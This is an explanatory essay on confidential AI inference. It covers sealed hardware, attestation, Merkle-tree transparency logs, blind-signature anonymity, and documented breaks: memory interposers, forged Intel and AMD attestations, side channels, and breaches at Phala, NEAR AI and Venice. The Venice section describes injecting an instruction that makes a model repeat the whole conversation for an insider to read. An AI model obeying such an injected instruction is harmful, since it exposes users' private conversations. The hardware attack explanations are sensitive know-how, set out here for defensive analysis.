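The paper gives as much attention to protecting models as to protecting users. In its design, the developer encrypts the weights before sending them to a cloud company, and a separate key service releases the key only to a TEE whose attestation shows that it is running approved code. For models with dangerous capabilities, the paper suggests that even the developer might give up direct access to the weights. It cites a RAND report that strongly recommended confidential computing for models that need protection from the most capable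 state-sponsored hackers.

Sealed hardware can protect a model's weights from theft, which gives developers a selfish reason to buy it and should make it cheaper and more common. But protecting the weights doesn't require developers to block their own access to users' prompts, so it gives them no reason to do so. Their software can still record every conversation from inside the sealed machine.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced EFS, a different kind of protection for businesses. According to 凤凰网科技, customers' data stays in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and automated monitoring sends its findings to the customer without anyone at Anthropic reading the text. Anthropic planned to make EFS generally available later that autumn at no charge, though customers pay their cloud companies for storage and traffic. EFS changes who holds the stored copies, which is different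 from preventing the operator from reading a prompt while the model is processing it.

### Why businesses came first

OpenAI began with businesses partly because many of them were refusing to send it their most sensitive data. Faisal says hospitals, banks, law firms and government agencies have often ruled out using an outside AI provider. OpenAI acknowledged in August that AI providers' requirements to keep sensitive content for safety monitoring can conflict with customers' security obligations. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that monitoring compatible with zero data retention could make AI easier to adopt in finance and healthcare. Altman also made a commercial case for stronger privacy, writing that it would "make frontier AI useful for a lot more work".

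Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict this, because most consumers don't withhold sensitive information the way a hospital's lawyers do. Consumers already tell ChatGPT about their debts and illnesses, so OpenAI would win fewer new customers by giving up its ability to read what they write.

OpenAI would also lose more by sealing consumers' conversations, which it uses for both training and ads. It would give up little by sealing business customers' data, apart from paying for the hardware, because it already leaves that data out of training by default. A program inside a TEE could perhaps choose an ad without revealing the conversation to OpenAI's staff, but collecting the same conversation for training would defeat the purpose of sealing it. In the earlier formula, G is small for business data and large for consumer data, which means OpenAI has started by binding itself where it has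 the least to gain from breaking its promise.

There are also more innocent explanations. Sealed machines are still in short supply at OpenAI. The employee leading the project, identified only as Shekar, said the company was acquiring more confidential computing capacity to expand, and called the test a first step towards private intelligence for everyone. ChatGPT is also harder to seal than a simple request from a business's software, because its memories, chat history and web search would each need protection. And a provider has to be able to investigate failures and misuse. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that this is compatible with strong privacy, but it is probably easier to work out first with a few known companies than with hundreds of millions of people.

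OpenAI seems to intend a consumer version, because a job advertisement for its private computing team mentions private inference and storage for ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices. If the main obstacle is capacity, OpenAI will probably make sealed inference standard for consumers once it has enough machines. If the main obstacle is the value of consumers' data to OpenAI, it is more likely to offer sealed inference as a paid extra or a special mode that few people turn on.

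Apple, Meta and Google offered sealed inference to consumers first, but mostly for data they had not been using. Apple makes most of its money from devices and had promoted on-device processing as a reason to buy them. Meta could not read WhatsApp messages because of end-to-end encryption, and sending them to an ordinary AI server would have broken that protection. The Pixel features that Google moved to Private AI Compute had previously relied on models in the phone. By contrast, a developer that seals its main chat assistant would have to give up access it already has.

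## Published code, public logs and anonymous routing

An attestation identifies a server's program only by its hash, so outsiders need a way to match that hash to code they can examine, and users need to know they are all getting the same code.

### Matching a hash to code

*Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who trusts nobody. She could download the program's source code and every library and tool it depends on, and check them all for back doors. She would then compile the source into a binary, the form that a machine can run, and see whether its hash matches the one in the attestation.

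They consider this impossible in practice. Experts still find serious flaws in software years after its release, and cloud services often change every week, sometimes urgently to fix a security hole. They instead propose letting users connect without reading the code first, but keeping a permanent public record of every version. A few expert organizations could then investigate on everyone's behalf.

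Even an honest developer's code may fail the comparison, because compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different binaries. The compiler may record the time or a folder name, for example, and one different byte changes the hash. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical binary.

Without reproducible builds, a developer could publish harmless source code and run a binary built from different code. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review Private Processing before its launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that outsiders could not rebuild the server software from public sources. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes their warning that changing one instruction in one program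 could be enough to add a back door.

Researchers can also examine a binary directly. Apple publishes the binary of every production release, so researchers can be certain they have the program whose hash is in the attestation. But a binary lacks the names and comments that make source code readable, and a small back door is easy to miss.

The private inference company Tinfoil used GitHub, an outside code-hosting service, as a partial substitute for reproducible builds. According to Tinfoil (2025), GitHub automatically compiled the published source and signed a record of the source and tools it had used. Users had to trust GitHub for that step, and Tinfoil was developing reproducible builds to remove that need.

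Reproducible builds don't rule out a compromised compiler. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could add a back door to the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in their source code. One remedy is bootstrapping, building the compiler in stages from a program small enough to check by hand. Bressers (2026), in *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton*, introduces the problem as one that hardly anyone considers now.

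### How a Merkle tree log works

A transparency log is a public record whose keeper can add entries but can't remove or alter them unnoticed. Many logs make such tampering detectable with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash.

Suppose a log has eight entries, A to H, each recording one version of the server software. The keeper hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, called the root, is left, and then signs the root. Changing any entry would change its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

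A phone that has received the hash of version C in an attestation can check that C is in the log. The keeper supplies three more hashes: the one for D, the one for the pair AB, and the one for the group EFGH. The phone then does the following:

1. It combines C with D to get the hash for CD.
2. It combines AB with CD to get the hash for ABCD.
3. It combines ABCD with EFGH and compares the result with the signed root.

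If they match, C is in the log, because nobody knows a practical way to invent hashes that would lead to the same root.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes. At the usual 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 640 bytes, while downloading every entry's hash would take about 34 megabytes. As Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues point out, the proof can also travel with the software, so the phone doesn't have to contact the log.

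The keeper can prove in a similar way that it hasn't altered the log's history. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, A to F, and has since gained G and H. Yesterday's root combined the hash for ABCD with the hash for EF. Today's root combines the hash for ABCD with the hash for EFGH, which combines the hashes for EF and GH. The keeper gives an auditor the hashes for ABCD, EF and GH. She combines the first two and gets the root she saved yesterday, then combines all three and gets today's root. Both roots are built from the same hashes for ABCD and EF, so the first six entries are unchanged.

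These proofs show that a version is in the log but not that it is the latest, so a cloud company could keep running an old version with a known flaw. Meta addresses this by making versions expire, usually within weeks for the basic server software. WhatsApp also checks a list of withdrawn versions, which Meta republishes every three hours.

### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest keeper could mount a split-view attack by maintaining two logs. The keeper shows one journalist's phone a log containing a version of the software that copies messages, and shows everyone else, including researchers, a log without that version. Each log is a valid Merkle tree with a consistent history, so every proof succeeds. The victims can discover the attack only by comparing roots with other people.

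Independent witnesses can make that comparison for them. A witness remembers the last root it saw and signs a new one only if the keeper proves that the new log extends the old one. Phones then reject any root that too few witnesses have signed. Witnesses don't have to read the software, so the work takes little effort.

Suppose phones require signatures from three of five witnesses. Any two groups of three share at least one member, and an honest witness never signs two conflicting histories, so the keeper would need at least one dishonest witness to get both signed. Requiring four signatures would raise the minimum to three, but the service would stop if two witnesses went offline.

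Meta relies on one outside company, Cloudflare, to keep its log. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that this log is a simple list, not a Merkle tree. Cloudflare signs each entry, and WhatsApp refuses to connect to a server whose software lacks that signature. Meta could therefore create a second log only with Cloudflare's help. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists this dependence on a single honest party among its 28 findings but rates it only "informational".

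According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), WhatsApp users can export a report of their sessions that contains Cloudflare's signature and a counter that rises by one with each signature. If the public list had no matching entry, the report would be strong evidence of a split view. But the reports are off by default, so few people are likely to have one.

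### Hiding who is asking

A log exposes weakened software, but an operator could also tamper with a machine that runs approved software and send a particular person's requests to it. Apple and Meta try to prevent this targeting by making requests anonymous before anyone chooses a server. This anonymity is the main part of non-targetability.

The first step is to hide the user's network address. The phone adds a second layer of encryption to its encrypted message and sends it through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the phone's address but can't decrypt the request. It removes the address and passes the request to the developer's gateway, which decrypts the outer layer and chooses a server. The gateway doesn't receive the phone's address and can't decrypt the inner message.

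The service still has to check that the sender is a legitimate user. An account number would identify her, so Apple uses blind signatures, which let the service sign a token without seeing it. In a toy version, the service's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. It signs a number by raising it to the power of 7, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder.

1. The phone picks a token, 17, and a secret blinding number, 2. It multiplies 17 by 2³ to get 136, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 4.
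2. The service checks the user's account and signs the 4. Since 4⁷ is 16,384, the remainder is 16, which it sends back.
3. The phone divides 16 by its blinding number and gets 8. This is a valid signature for 17.
4. Later, the phone sends 17 and 8 anonymously through the relay. The service cubes 8 to get 512, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 17, so it knows that it signed this token.

The service can't tell whose token it was. It saw only 4 and 16 when it checked the account, and almost any other token could have produced those numbers with a different blinding number. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the private one. Apple's tokens work once, while Meta's anonymous credentials work a limited number of times.

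Suppose an operator has tampered with one of 1,000 servers and wants to read a journalist's questions. If her requests carry her name, the operator can send them all to that server. If they are anonymous and each goes to a randomly chosen server, a request has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the tampered one. To have a 50% chance of reading a given request, the operator would have to tamper with 500 servers, which would be expensive and hard to hide.

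But if the journalist sends 1,000 requests, there is about a 63% chance that at least one reaches the tampered server, and the text of that request may reveal who she is.

### How anonymity can fail

The companies that run the relay and the gateway can identify users if they combine their records. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as Apple's relay companies, and Meta uses Fastly. These companies have reputations to protect, but outsiders can't observe whether they keep their records separate from the gateway's.

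A gateway could also identify people without the relay's help by giving each phone a different encryption key and noting which key each request uses. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's original design allowed this. Meta now distributes its keys through Fastly, so that it can't give one person a special key. Apple enters its keys in its transparency log.

Timing is harder to disguise. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* reports that Trail of Bits also warned about matching anonymous tokens to the times of requests. If a phone identifies itself to collect a token and an anonymous request arrives a second later, the operator can guess that both came from the same person. Location creates a similar problem in regions with few users, where only a few people could have sent a given request.

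For some features, Meta uses the relay only while choosing a server. The phone then connects to that server directly, which may reveal the phone's IP address to Meta. Meta limits how often a phone can retry and requires a minimum number of servers to choose from. Without these limits, an operator could repeatedly break a known user's connection until her phone connected to the server the operator wanted.

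Apple says outsiders can check its choice of servers for statistical bias. But Trail of Bits' *PCC*, written when Apple announced the system in 2024, argued that an attacker who controlled the equipment choosing the servers could probably fake those statistics. To detect fraud, Apple also attaches eight bits of undisclosed information when issuing tokens. These bits could sort users into 256 groups, although Apple processes them only inside sealed hardware.

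### What the companies publish

The table compares four services, including the cloud processing offered with the journal app solstone.

| Service | What outsiders can inspect | Who keeps the log | Can outsiders rebuild the server software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | All production binaries and some source code | Apple | Not fully, as of late 2025 |
| Meta, Private Processing | Binaries, for researchers whom Meta considers eligible | Cloudflare | Not fully, as of late 2025 |
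| Tinfoil | Application source code | Sigstore, an outside service | Not yet, as of January 2025 |
| Solstone | The app's source code and a recipe for building the server software | No outside log yet | Partly, but no independent group had done so by November 2026 |

Meta logs the hashes of its models and system prompts but keeps their contents private. If it told the model to favour a lender, outsiders could see that the prompt had changed but not how. Publishing the prompt would expose such a crude instruction. Publishing the model's weights would help less, because nobody can reliably find a trained preference by reading billions of numbers. Public logs therefore protect users' data much better than they protect users' attention.

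### Who reads the code

A public record deters a developer only if the developer expects somebody to examine it. Apple makes its record easier to examine than most companies do. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple also offers up to $250,000 for a remote attack that exposes a user's request, and up to $1 million for one that lets the attacker run any code with any permissions.

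Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid a Sentry researcher $150,000 for a flaw, found with these tools, that could have undermined the system's privacy guarantees. This is good evidence that people read Apple's releases, but weaker evidence that they would catch a deliberate back door, which its author would try to hide. Volunteer auditors have missed flaws in the AI services Venice and NEAR AI. Apple also pays the rewards itself, so the program is better suited to finding mistakes than to exposing misconduct by the company.

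Most users will never look at the code, but publishing it may reassure them even if nobody else looks at it either. A user study in *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) found that greater transparency made participants more comfortable, but they also misunderstood what it meant.

### Who controls the next release

Apple and Meta can each approve new server software at any time, so their commitments bind them only until the next release, and after that only if somebody notices what has changed.

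Outside researchers can take months to notice a problem in a release. Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates are available. Until then, researchers may have only a hash. Meta also holds back some releases, typically for up to 90 days, when they contain security fixes that other companies have shared in confidence. Publishing such a fix immediately could show criminals how to attack systems that still have the flaw. But Meta has a new base version every week, so it may have replaced a version long before anyone outside can read it.

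The log still limits how long a developer can cheat in secret. In the earlier invented example, using conversations for ads was worth $40 million a year, so 90 days would be worth about $10 million. If exposure would cost the developer $200 million, even a 5% chance that someone finds the code afterwards would cancel the gain. The developer can't substitute an innocent binary because its hash wouldn't match the log, and never publishing a binary would look suspicious. This deterrent is weaker for a company that is about to fail or be sold.

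A developer can restrict new releases by compiling the expected hashes into the user's app, as solstone does, although its makers also control app updates. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes a looser version, in which the app contains Cloudflare's public key but not the hash of each release. Meta can update its servers every week without changing the app, but would have to change the app to replace Cloudflare as the log's keeper.

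A waiting period would be a stronger safeguard, because if phones refused any version of the code that had been public for less than two weeks, researchers could read it before it handled anyone's messages. Apple and Meta instead allow themselves to use some versions before publishing them. Like the delays that Kydland and Prescott proposed, a waiting period would need an exception, in this case for urgent security fixes.

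Outside co-signers who had to approve each release could shorten the wait, depending on what they certified. Cloudflare signs to confirm that Meta has logged a release, not that the release is harmless. Cloudflare also holds a hash of the code for WhatsApp's website, and a browser extension checks the page against it. This check would expose the kind of altered page that could steal a Bel-0 user's key, unless the alteration was also in Cloudflare's record.

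Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest that the log could reject releases that fail automatic checks. For example, it could require a reproducible build, or proof that the developer has deposited the build files with someone else. These checks are quick enough for urgent fixes and would preserve evidence, but they can't detect every harmful program.

Paid auditors can look for harm directly. In February 2025, six consultants from Trail of Bits spent a combined 12 weeks examining Meta's system, with full access to the source code. They found ways for insiders to target particular users, and faults in the log that would have stopped researchers from listing all the software that handled messages. Meta fixed these before launch. The auditors did not test physical attacks or examine Fastly's relay software, and Meta has updated the system many times since the audit. Apple has commissioned a recurring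 kind of audit for one part of its system. Apple says an independent auditor examined whether its controls over preparing servers worked throughout a set period. This helps show that the servers are genuine, but new software still needs to be reviewed separately.

Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay between logging a version and publishing it. When a confidential security fix prevents Meta from meeting that deadline, an outside reviewer would examine the changes privately and publish a verdict. This would give users some protection during the months when researchers can't see the code, although Meta would still choose and pay the reviewer.

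## How confidential inference has been broken

Public logs and audits protect users only if attestations are genuine. In 2025 researchers forged attestations with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Others have since used software alone to extract a secret that AMD's attestations rely on, and intruders have broken into services that advertised sealed hardware. Several of these attacks are easiest for whoever owns the building where the server is kept, and that may be the developer.

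### Tapping the memory

A server's working memory sits on circuit boards that plug into slots. In a TEE, the processor encrypts data before sending it to these boards, so anyone who taps the connection sees only ciphertext. An attacker can tap the connection with an interposer, a small board that fits between the memory and its slot.

Current server TEEs use deterministic encryption, so the same data stored at the same memory address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. For example, a program might store single digits at one address, where 7 always becomes QF and 3 becomes ZB. An eavesdropper who sees QF, ZB, QF can't read the digits, but she knows the first and third are the same. If she can make the program store digits she already knows, she can record the ciphertext for each of the ten and then read every digit the program stores there.

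A chip can prevent this by mixing in a value that changes with every write. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Intel's older TEE for personal computers did this, but that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that Intel switched to deterministic encryption to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The old limit was too low for even a small language model, which needs several gigabytes.

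Earlier research had estimated that tapping a server's memory would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Their attack worked on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. They controlled the server's operating system, as a dishonest operator would, which let them make the data they wanted pass through the connection they were watching.

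Their main target was the private key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. For each signature, the processor picks a fresh secret number and combines it with the key. The signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, the key and the number, so it reveals neither. But the processor works through the number a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it fetches an entry from a table in memory. Chuang and colleagues matched the ciphertext of each fetched entry against the ciphertexts of the whole table. This let them recover the number from a single signature and then solve the equation for the key.

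The server was fully up to date, and Intel's system rated it as trusted. With the server's key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a statement that a program was running in a sealed Intel machine when it was running on an ordinary computer.

Chuang and colleagues also got past the GPU's separate attestation, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model that passed NVIDIA's check with no TEE protecting it. If a real service did this, a user's device would report that everything was in order and send the message about the lump to a machine whose operator could read it.

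AMD's newest server processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor to prevent this kind of analysis, but someone tapping the wires can still see it. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a sealed AMD virtual machine. They also used a single machine to obtain the master key shared by every machine in Secret, a blockchain system. Intel told them that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

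Two other attacks from 2025 used interposers. WireTap, by an overlapping group of researchers, extracted an attestation key from Intel servers that use older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM's interposer redirects data instead of just reading it. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. AMD's record of which page belongs where doesn't prevent this, because it lists addresses and the interposer changes where they lead.

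### The root secret in AMD's Milan processors

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports an attack that forged attestations without opening the server. The attack targeted EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with the sealed virtual machines described earlier.

AMD expects to find flaws in the firmware, or built-in software, of its security processor, so it gives each firmware version a different signing key. The chip derives these keys by repeatedly hashing one secret, the root seed. In simplified form, it hashes the seed 245 times to get the secret for version 10's key and 244 times for version 11's. Anyone with version 11's secret can hash it once more to get version 10's, but nobody can reverse the hash to get version 11's secret from version 10's. A hacker who breaks into version 10 therefore can't sign as version 11, so users can protect themselves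 by insisting on the newer version.

This protection fails if someone obtains the root seed, because they can then compute the key for any version. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021, without technical details, to run their own code on the security processor under old firmware. They then found that AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that protect the seed, but had not properly stopped it from writing to them. This gave them two separate ways to recover the seed.

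The attacker needs full control of the host machine and the ability to replace its firmware, which administrators can often do remotely. A criminal would have to break into the operator's systems to get this access, but the operator already has it. Once a chip's seed has leaked, updating the firmware doesn't help its users, because the attacker can forge the new version's attestations too.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. AMD issues separate certificates for each generation of processors, so a service can tell users' devices to reject Milan. Shen and Qin reported the first flaw in January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it private until 12 May. For at least those four months, users who relied on Milan had no way to know that someone could forge the attestations they were checking.

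### Diverted connections and visible traffic

Even a genuine attestation may come from the wrong machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the encrypted connection it is supposed to protect. None prevented a relay attack, in which the user's device checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing.

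In a related attack, someone diverts the connection to a second sealed machine running identical software. Sakurai argues that this is harmless unless the attacker can physically tamper with the second machine, because its software protects the user just as well. Sakurai also argues that a robust protocol should resist relay attacks unless a private key leaks. If Sakurai is right, both attacks matter most when combined with something like an interposer.

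Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. Assistants usually send an answer in small encrypted pieces while the model is still writing it. "See your doctor" might arrive as pieces of three, five and seven characters, counting the spaces. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained language models to guess the text from the sequence of lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and identified the topic of 55%.

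In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft used the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to identify conversations about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering. For many of the 28 models they tested, every conversation the method flagged was about the chosen topic, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one. The method found only 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations, but that might be enough for a government that wants a list of suspects.

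Neither study attacked a TEE, but running a model in one does not change the length of its replies. McDonald and Bar Or found that adding random padding or sending several words at once made their attack less effective but did not stop it. Anonymous routing also helps, because an operator that guesses the topic of a reply still has to work out who received it.

### Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

Researchers carried out the attacks above. In November 2026 it emerged that intruders had also got into two companies that sell confidential inference, both times through ordinary software and settings.

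*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that Phala was apparently one of three providers that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos study, along with AtlasCloud and GMICloud. Intruders breached a Phala server through the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. The server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE was not protecting the prompts. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar cases in which Phala's customer traffic passed through software left in this mode.

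Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. That is a reasonable defence of the hardware, but customers had still paid for protection that was switched off. Phala also lost most of its business as a result. OpenRouter had been sending it about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent nothing after 11 November.

Phala, one of the three removed providers, sells only confidential inference. Miller calculates that the three together handled at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. Three small companies are too few to show whether services with TEEs are safer or less safe than those without.

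At NEAR AI, the TEE was switched on. The company ran its models with SGLang, an open-source program with an administrative function for updating a model's weights. This function can turn the data it receives into running code, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password. NEAR AI had never set one. It relied on its own proxy, which decrypts and checks incoming requests, to keep outsiders from reaching the function. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a flaw in the proxy to get a request through and ran malicious code on the server.

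According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have seen requests, including those in confidential mode, as the model processed them on that server on 8 November. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and took the chat histories of 18 older AI agents that were not in a TEE. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read stored conversations from its chat service. It revoked credentials, fixed the flaw on all its servers and notified the users it had confirmed were affected.

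A user who checked NEAR AI's attestation that day would probably have seen nothing wrong. The attestation identified the software that the server had started with, which was the published version, and the missing password was a flaw in that version. A dishonest developer might build a back door the same way, by leaving an administrative function unprotected in published code, using it quietly, and calling it an oversight if anyone noticed.

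The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, nearly noticed NEAR AI's mistake. It had published reviews of every version of the server software since July. In August it pointed out that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outsiders from reaching them. By its own account, it missed both steps of the attack: the flaw in the proxy and the function that could run code.

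The weakness in Venice's service was in how it handled replies. Venice is a reseller that passes encrypted prompts to sealed machines run by other companies. The sealed machine needs the user's public key to encrypt an answer. In the format Venice used, that key was in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrote every time. A Venice employee, or a criminal who had broken in, could substitute their own key, and the sealed machine would then encrypt the answer for them instead of the user.

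A security researcher known as KTibow found this weakness and pointed out that it endangered prompts as well as answers. Someone could add an instruction telling the model to repeat everything said so far, then read the whole conversation in the reply. KTibow showed that an insider could do this but did not show that anyone had. A safer design would put the reply key inside the encrypted message, so only the user's device could choose it.

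Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had examined the same code and missed the problem. Miller adds that the software these three companies use has had only one professional audit, a 2025 review of a shared component called dstack, and that no private inference provider he knows of has a reward programme covering it.

Paid auditors had more success with Meta's Private Processing. Trail of Bits wrote in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". A small company may not be able to afford a review like Meta's, but without one, its customers rely heavily on people who read code in their spare time.

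### When the operator is the attacker

Better passwords and audits can fix mistakes like NEAR AI's, but they do not stop an operator with an interposer. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, so they do not promise that their TEEs will withstand them. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud".

Many people adopt TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs the machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes the technology's appeal as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. A physical attack undoes that separation. BuilderNet, for example, uses Intel's TEE to handle cryptocurrency transactions worth millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could use such an attack to extract the system's secrets and trade ahead of its users without being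 detected.

The chip makers' guarantee does not cover attacks by someone with physical access to the machines. This exclusion is tolerable when a hospital rents sealed machines from Amazon, because the hospital mainly wants protection from hackers and other customers, and Amazon has little interest in its records. But a developer that runs an AI assistant in its own data centre has physical access to the machines and a use for the conversations, so the guarantee does not protect users from the party they are worried about.

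Data centres have guards, cameras and locked cages, which are a good defence against burglars attaching an interposer unnoticed and a fairly good one against a rogue technician. These measures are a common reply to concerns about interposers, but they don't protect users if the company's management decides to attach one, because the guards work for the company.

A dishonest developer might be able to cheat without touching its data centre, by buying one Intel server, extracting the key in a laboratory, and using it to forge attestations for ordinary machines. The public log of software would not expose this, because the forged attestations would contain the hash of an approved program. Even if the laboratory and a small team cost $5 million, the developer's incentives would barely change. With the earlier invented figures (a $40 million gain and a $200 million loss if discovered), the developer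 would keep its promise if it thought the chance of discovery was at least 17.5%, compared with 20% if there were no technical restraint.

A stronger defence of TEEs is that they make exploitation hard to pass off as an accident. On an ordinary server, one engineer can turn on logging during an outage and forget to turn it off. On a sealed server, the company would need people to extract a key, build false servers and send users' requests to them. Each of them would know they were taking part in a fraud, and any of them could go to a journalist or a regulator. Courts and customers would also be less forgiving. A TEE therefore probably increases both the chance of discovery and the penalty, even though defeating it costs little.

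If that is right, confidential inference protects users from hackers, careless engineers and curious employees much more than from a determined management. It deters management mostly by making a scandal more likely and more serious, a threat that matters less to a company close to bankruptcy.

### Who should hold the machines

A developer can partly address this problem by writing the software itself and having a cloud company guard the hardware. The developer then can't attach an interposer, and the cloud company can't approve new software. OpenAI already rents much of its computing power, so it might be able to do this without moving its workloads.

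The arrangement depends on the two companies not colluding. A cloud company may be tempted to help a leading AI developer cheat, since such developers are very large customers and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in them. But a cloud company that helped one customer cheat would alarm thousands of others who keep secrets on its machines.

Users also need evidence that the machine is in the cloud company's building, since the developer could otherwise forge attestations with a key from its own laboratory. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to provide it. The user's device receives both the chip maker's attestation and a statement from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what a computer loads as it starts. The cloud company certifies the TPM. The design links the two so that an attacker can't combine an attestation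 from one machine with a TPM's statement from another. If this link fails, the user still has the ordinary protection of the TEE.

Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested" third party because, they argue, it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by carrying out an attack than it could gain. This may be true of Google when it hosts another company's model. But when Google hosts Gemini, it is both the developer and the data centre operator, so the second statement adds little.

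TEE Anchor is simpler. The organization that owns a machine signs a certificate containing its processor's unique identifier, and a user's device checks that this identifier matches the processor whose key signed the attestation. This stops an outsider from using a key extracted in a laboratory, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, and the organization never signed a certificate for that processor. Sakurai measured a delay of about five milliseconds, compared with roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds for TPM statements. But a delay of half a second at the start of a conversation is acceptable if using a TPM brings in a second company.

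Sakurai's design explicitly does not defend against attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines. A dishonest developer could sign a certificate for the server in its laboratory, and every check would pass. The method shows who is responsible for a machine, which is useful for choosing between cloud companies but does not restrain the company that signs the certificate.

In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several independent organizations jointly maintain a public registry that links each processor's identifier to a physical location. Before adding a machine, members may inspect it in person and attach a beacon that reveals tampering, and a majority must approve each addition. A developer would therefore have trouble registering a server that sits on a laboratory bench. It could still open a registered machine later, so the protection depends heavily on how reliably the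 beacon reveals tampering and whether anyone returns to check it. The process is also slow and expensive for a company with hundreds of thousands of processors.

Apple's public record of hardware serves a similar purpose, although Apple maintains it alone. If users' devices accept only listed machines, Apple can't add a false server without leaving an entry that outsiders can find later. A false entry may look like a real one, but if a stolen key is discovered, investigators can check whether Apple had listed the processor it came from.

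When Apple's system runs in Google's data centres, it combines this record with split custody and a rule that attestations must rest on hardware from two independent suppliers. The rule is a sensible response to TEE.fail, as long as both attestations provably come from the same machine. Otherwise an attacker could borrow one from another machine, as Chuang and colleagues did with NVIDIA's. The two attestations are also less independent than they appear if one rests on Google's own Titan chip and the other on a processor that Google could tap.

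| Safeguard | Who vouches for the machine | Can a developer that owns the data centre get round it? |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | The machine's owner | Yes, it can certify a machine it has tampered with |
| TPM statement from the data centre | The cloud company | Yes, because it is also the cloud company |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations | Only by tampering after registration or deceiving the inspectors |
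| Apple's record of hardware | Apple | Yes, but the false machine stays on the public record |

Separate custody makes the second of these much stronger, and costs little for a developer that already rents its machines. For companies such as Google and Meta, which run their own data centres, repeated inspections by outsiders would be the closest substitute. None of these measures fixes deterministic encryption, because doing so requires new processors.

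### Private messages and chat assistants

Digital-rights groups have been especially critical of TEEs in messaging apps. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) present the Electronic Frontier Foundation's position in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. They argue that AI features blur the mathematical guarantee of end-to-end encryption. They are less concerned when the AI runs entirely on a person's phone, but question whether TEEs solve the problem when it runs on a company's server.

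Meta maintains that its servers fall within the guarantee. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025) states that only the user's device and the selected TEEs can decrypt a request. That fairly describes who is supposed to have the key, but Meta owns the machines that contain those TEEs, so its claim is weaker than the same claim about two phones held by their users.

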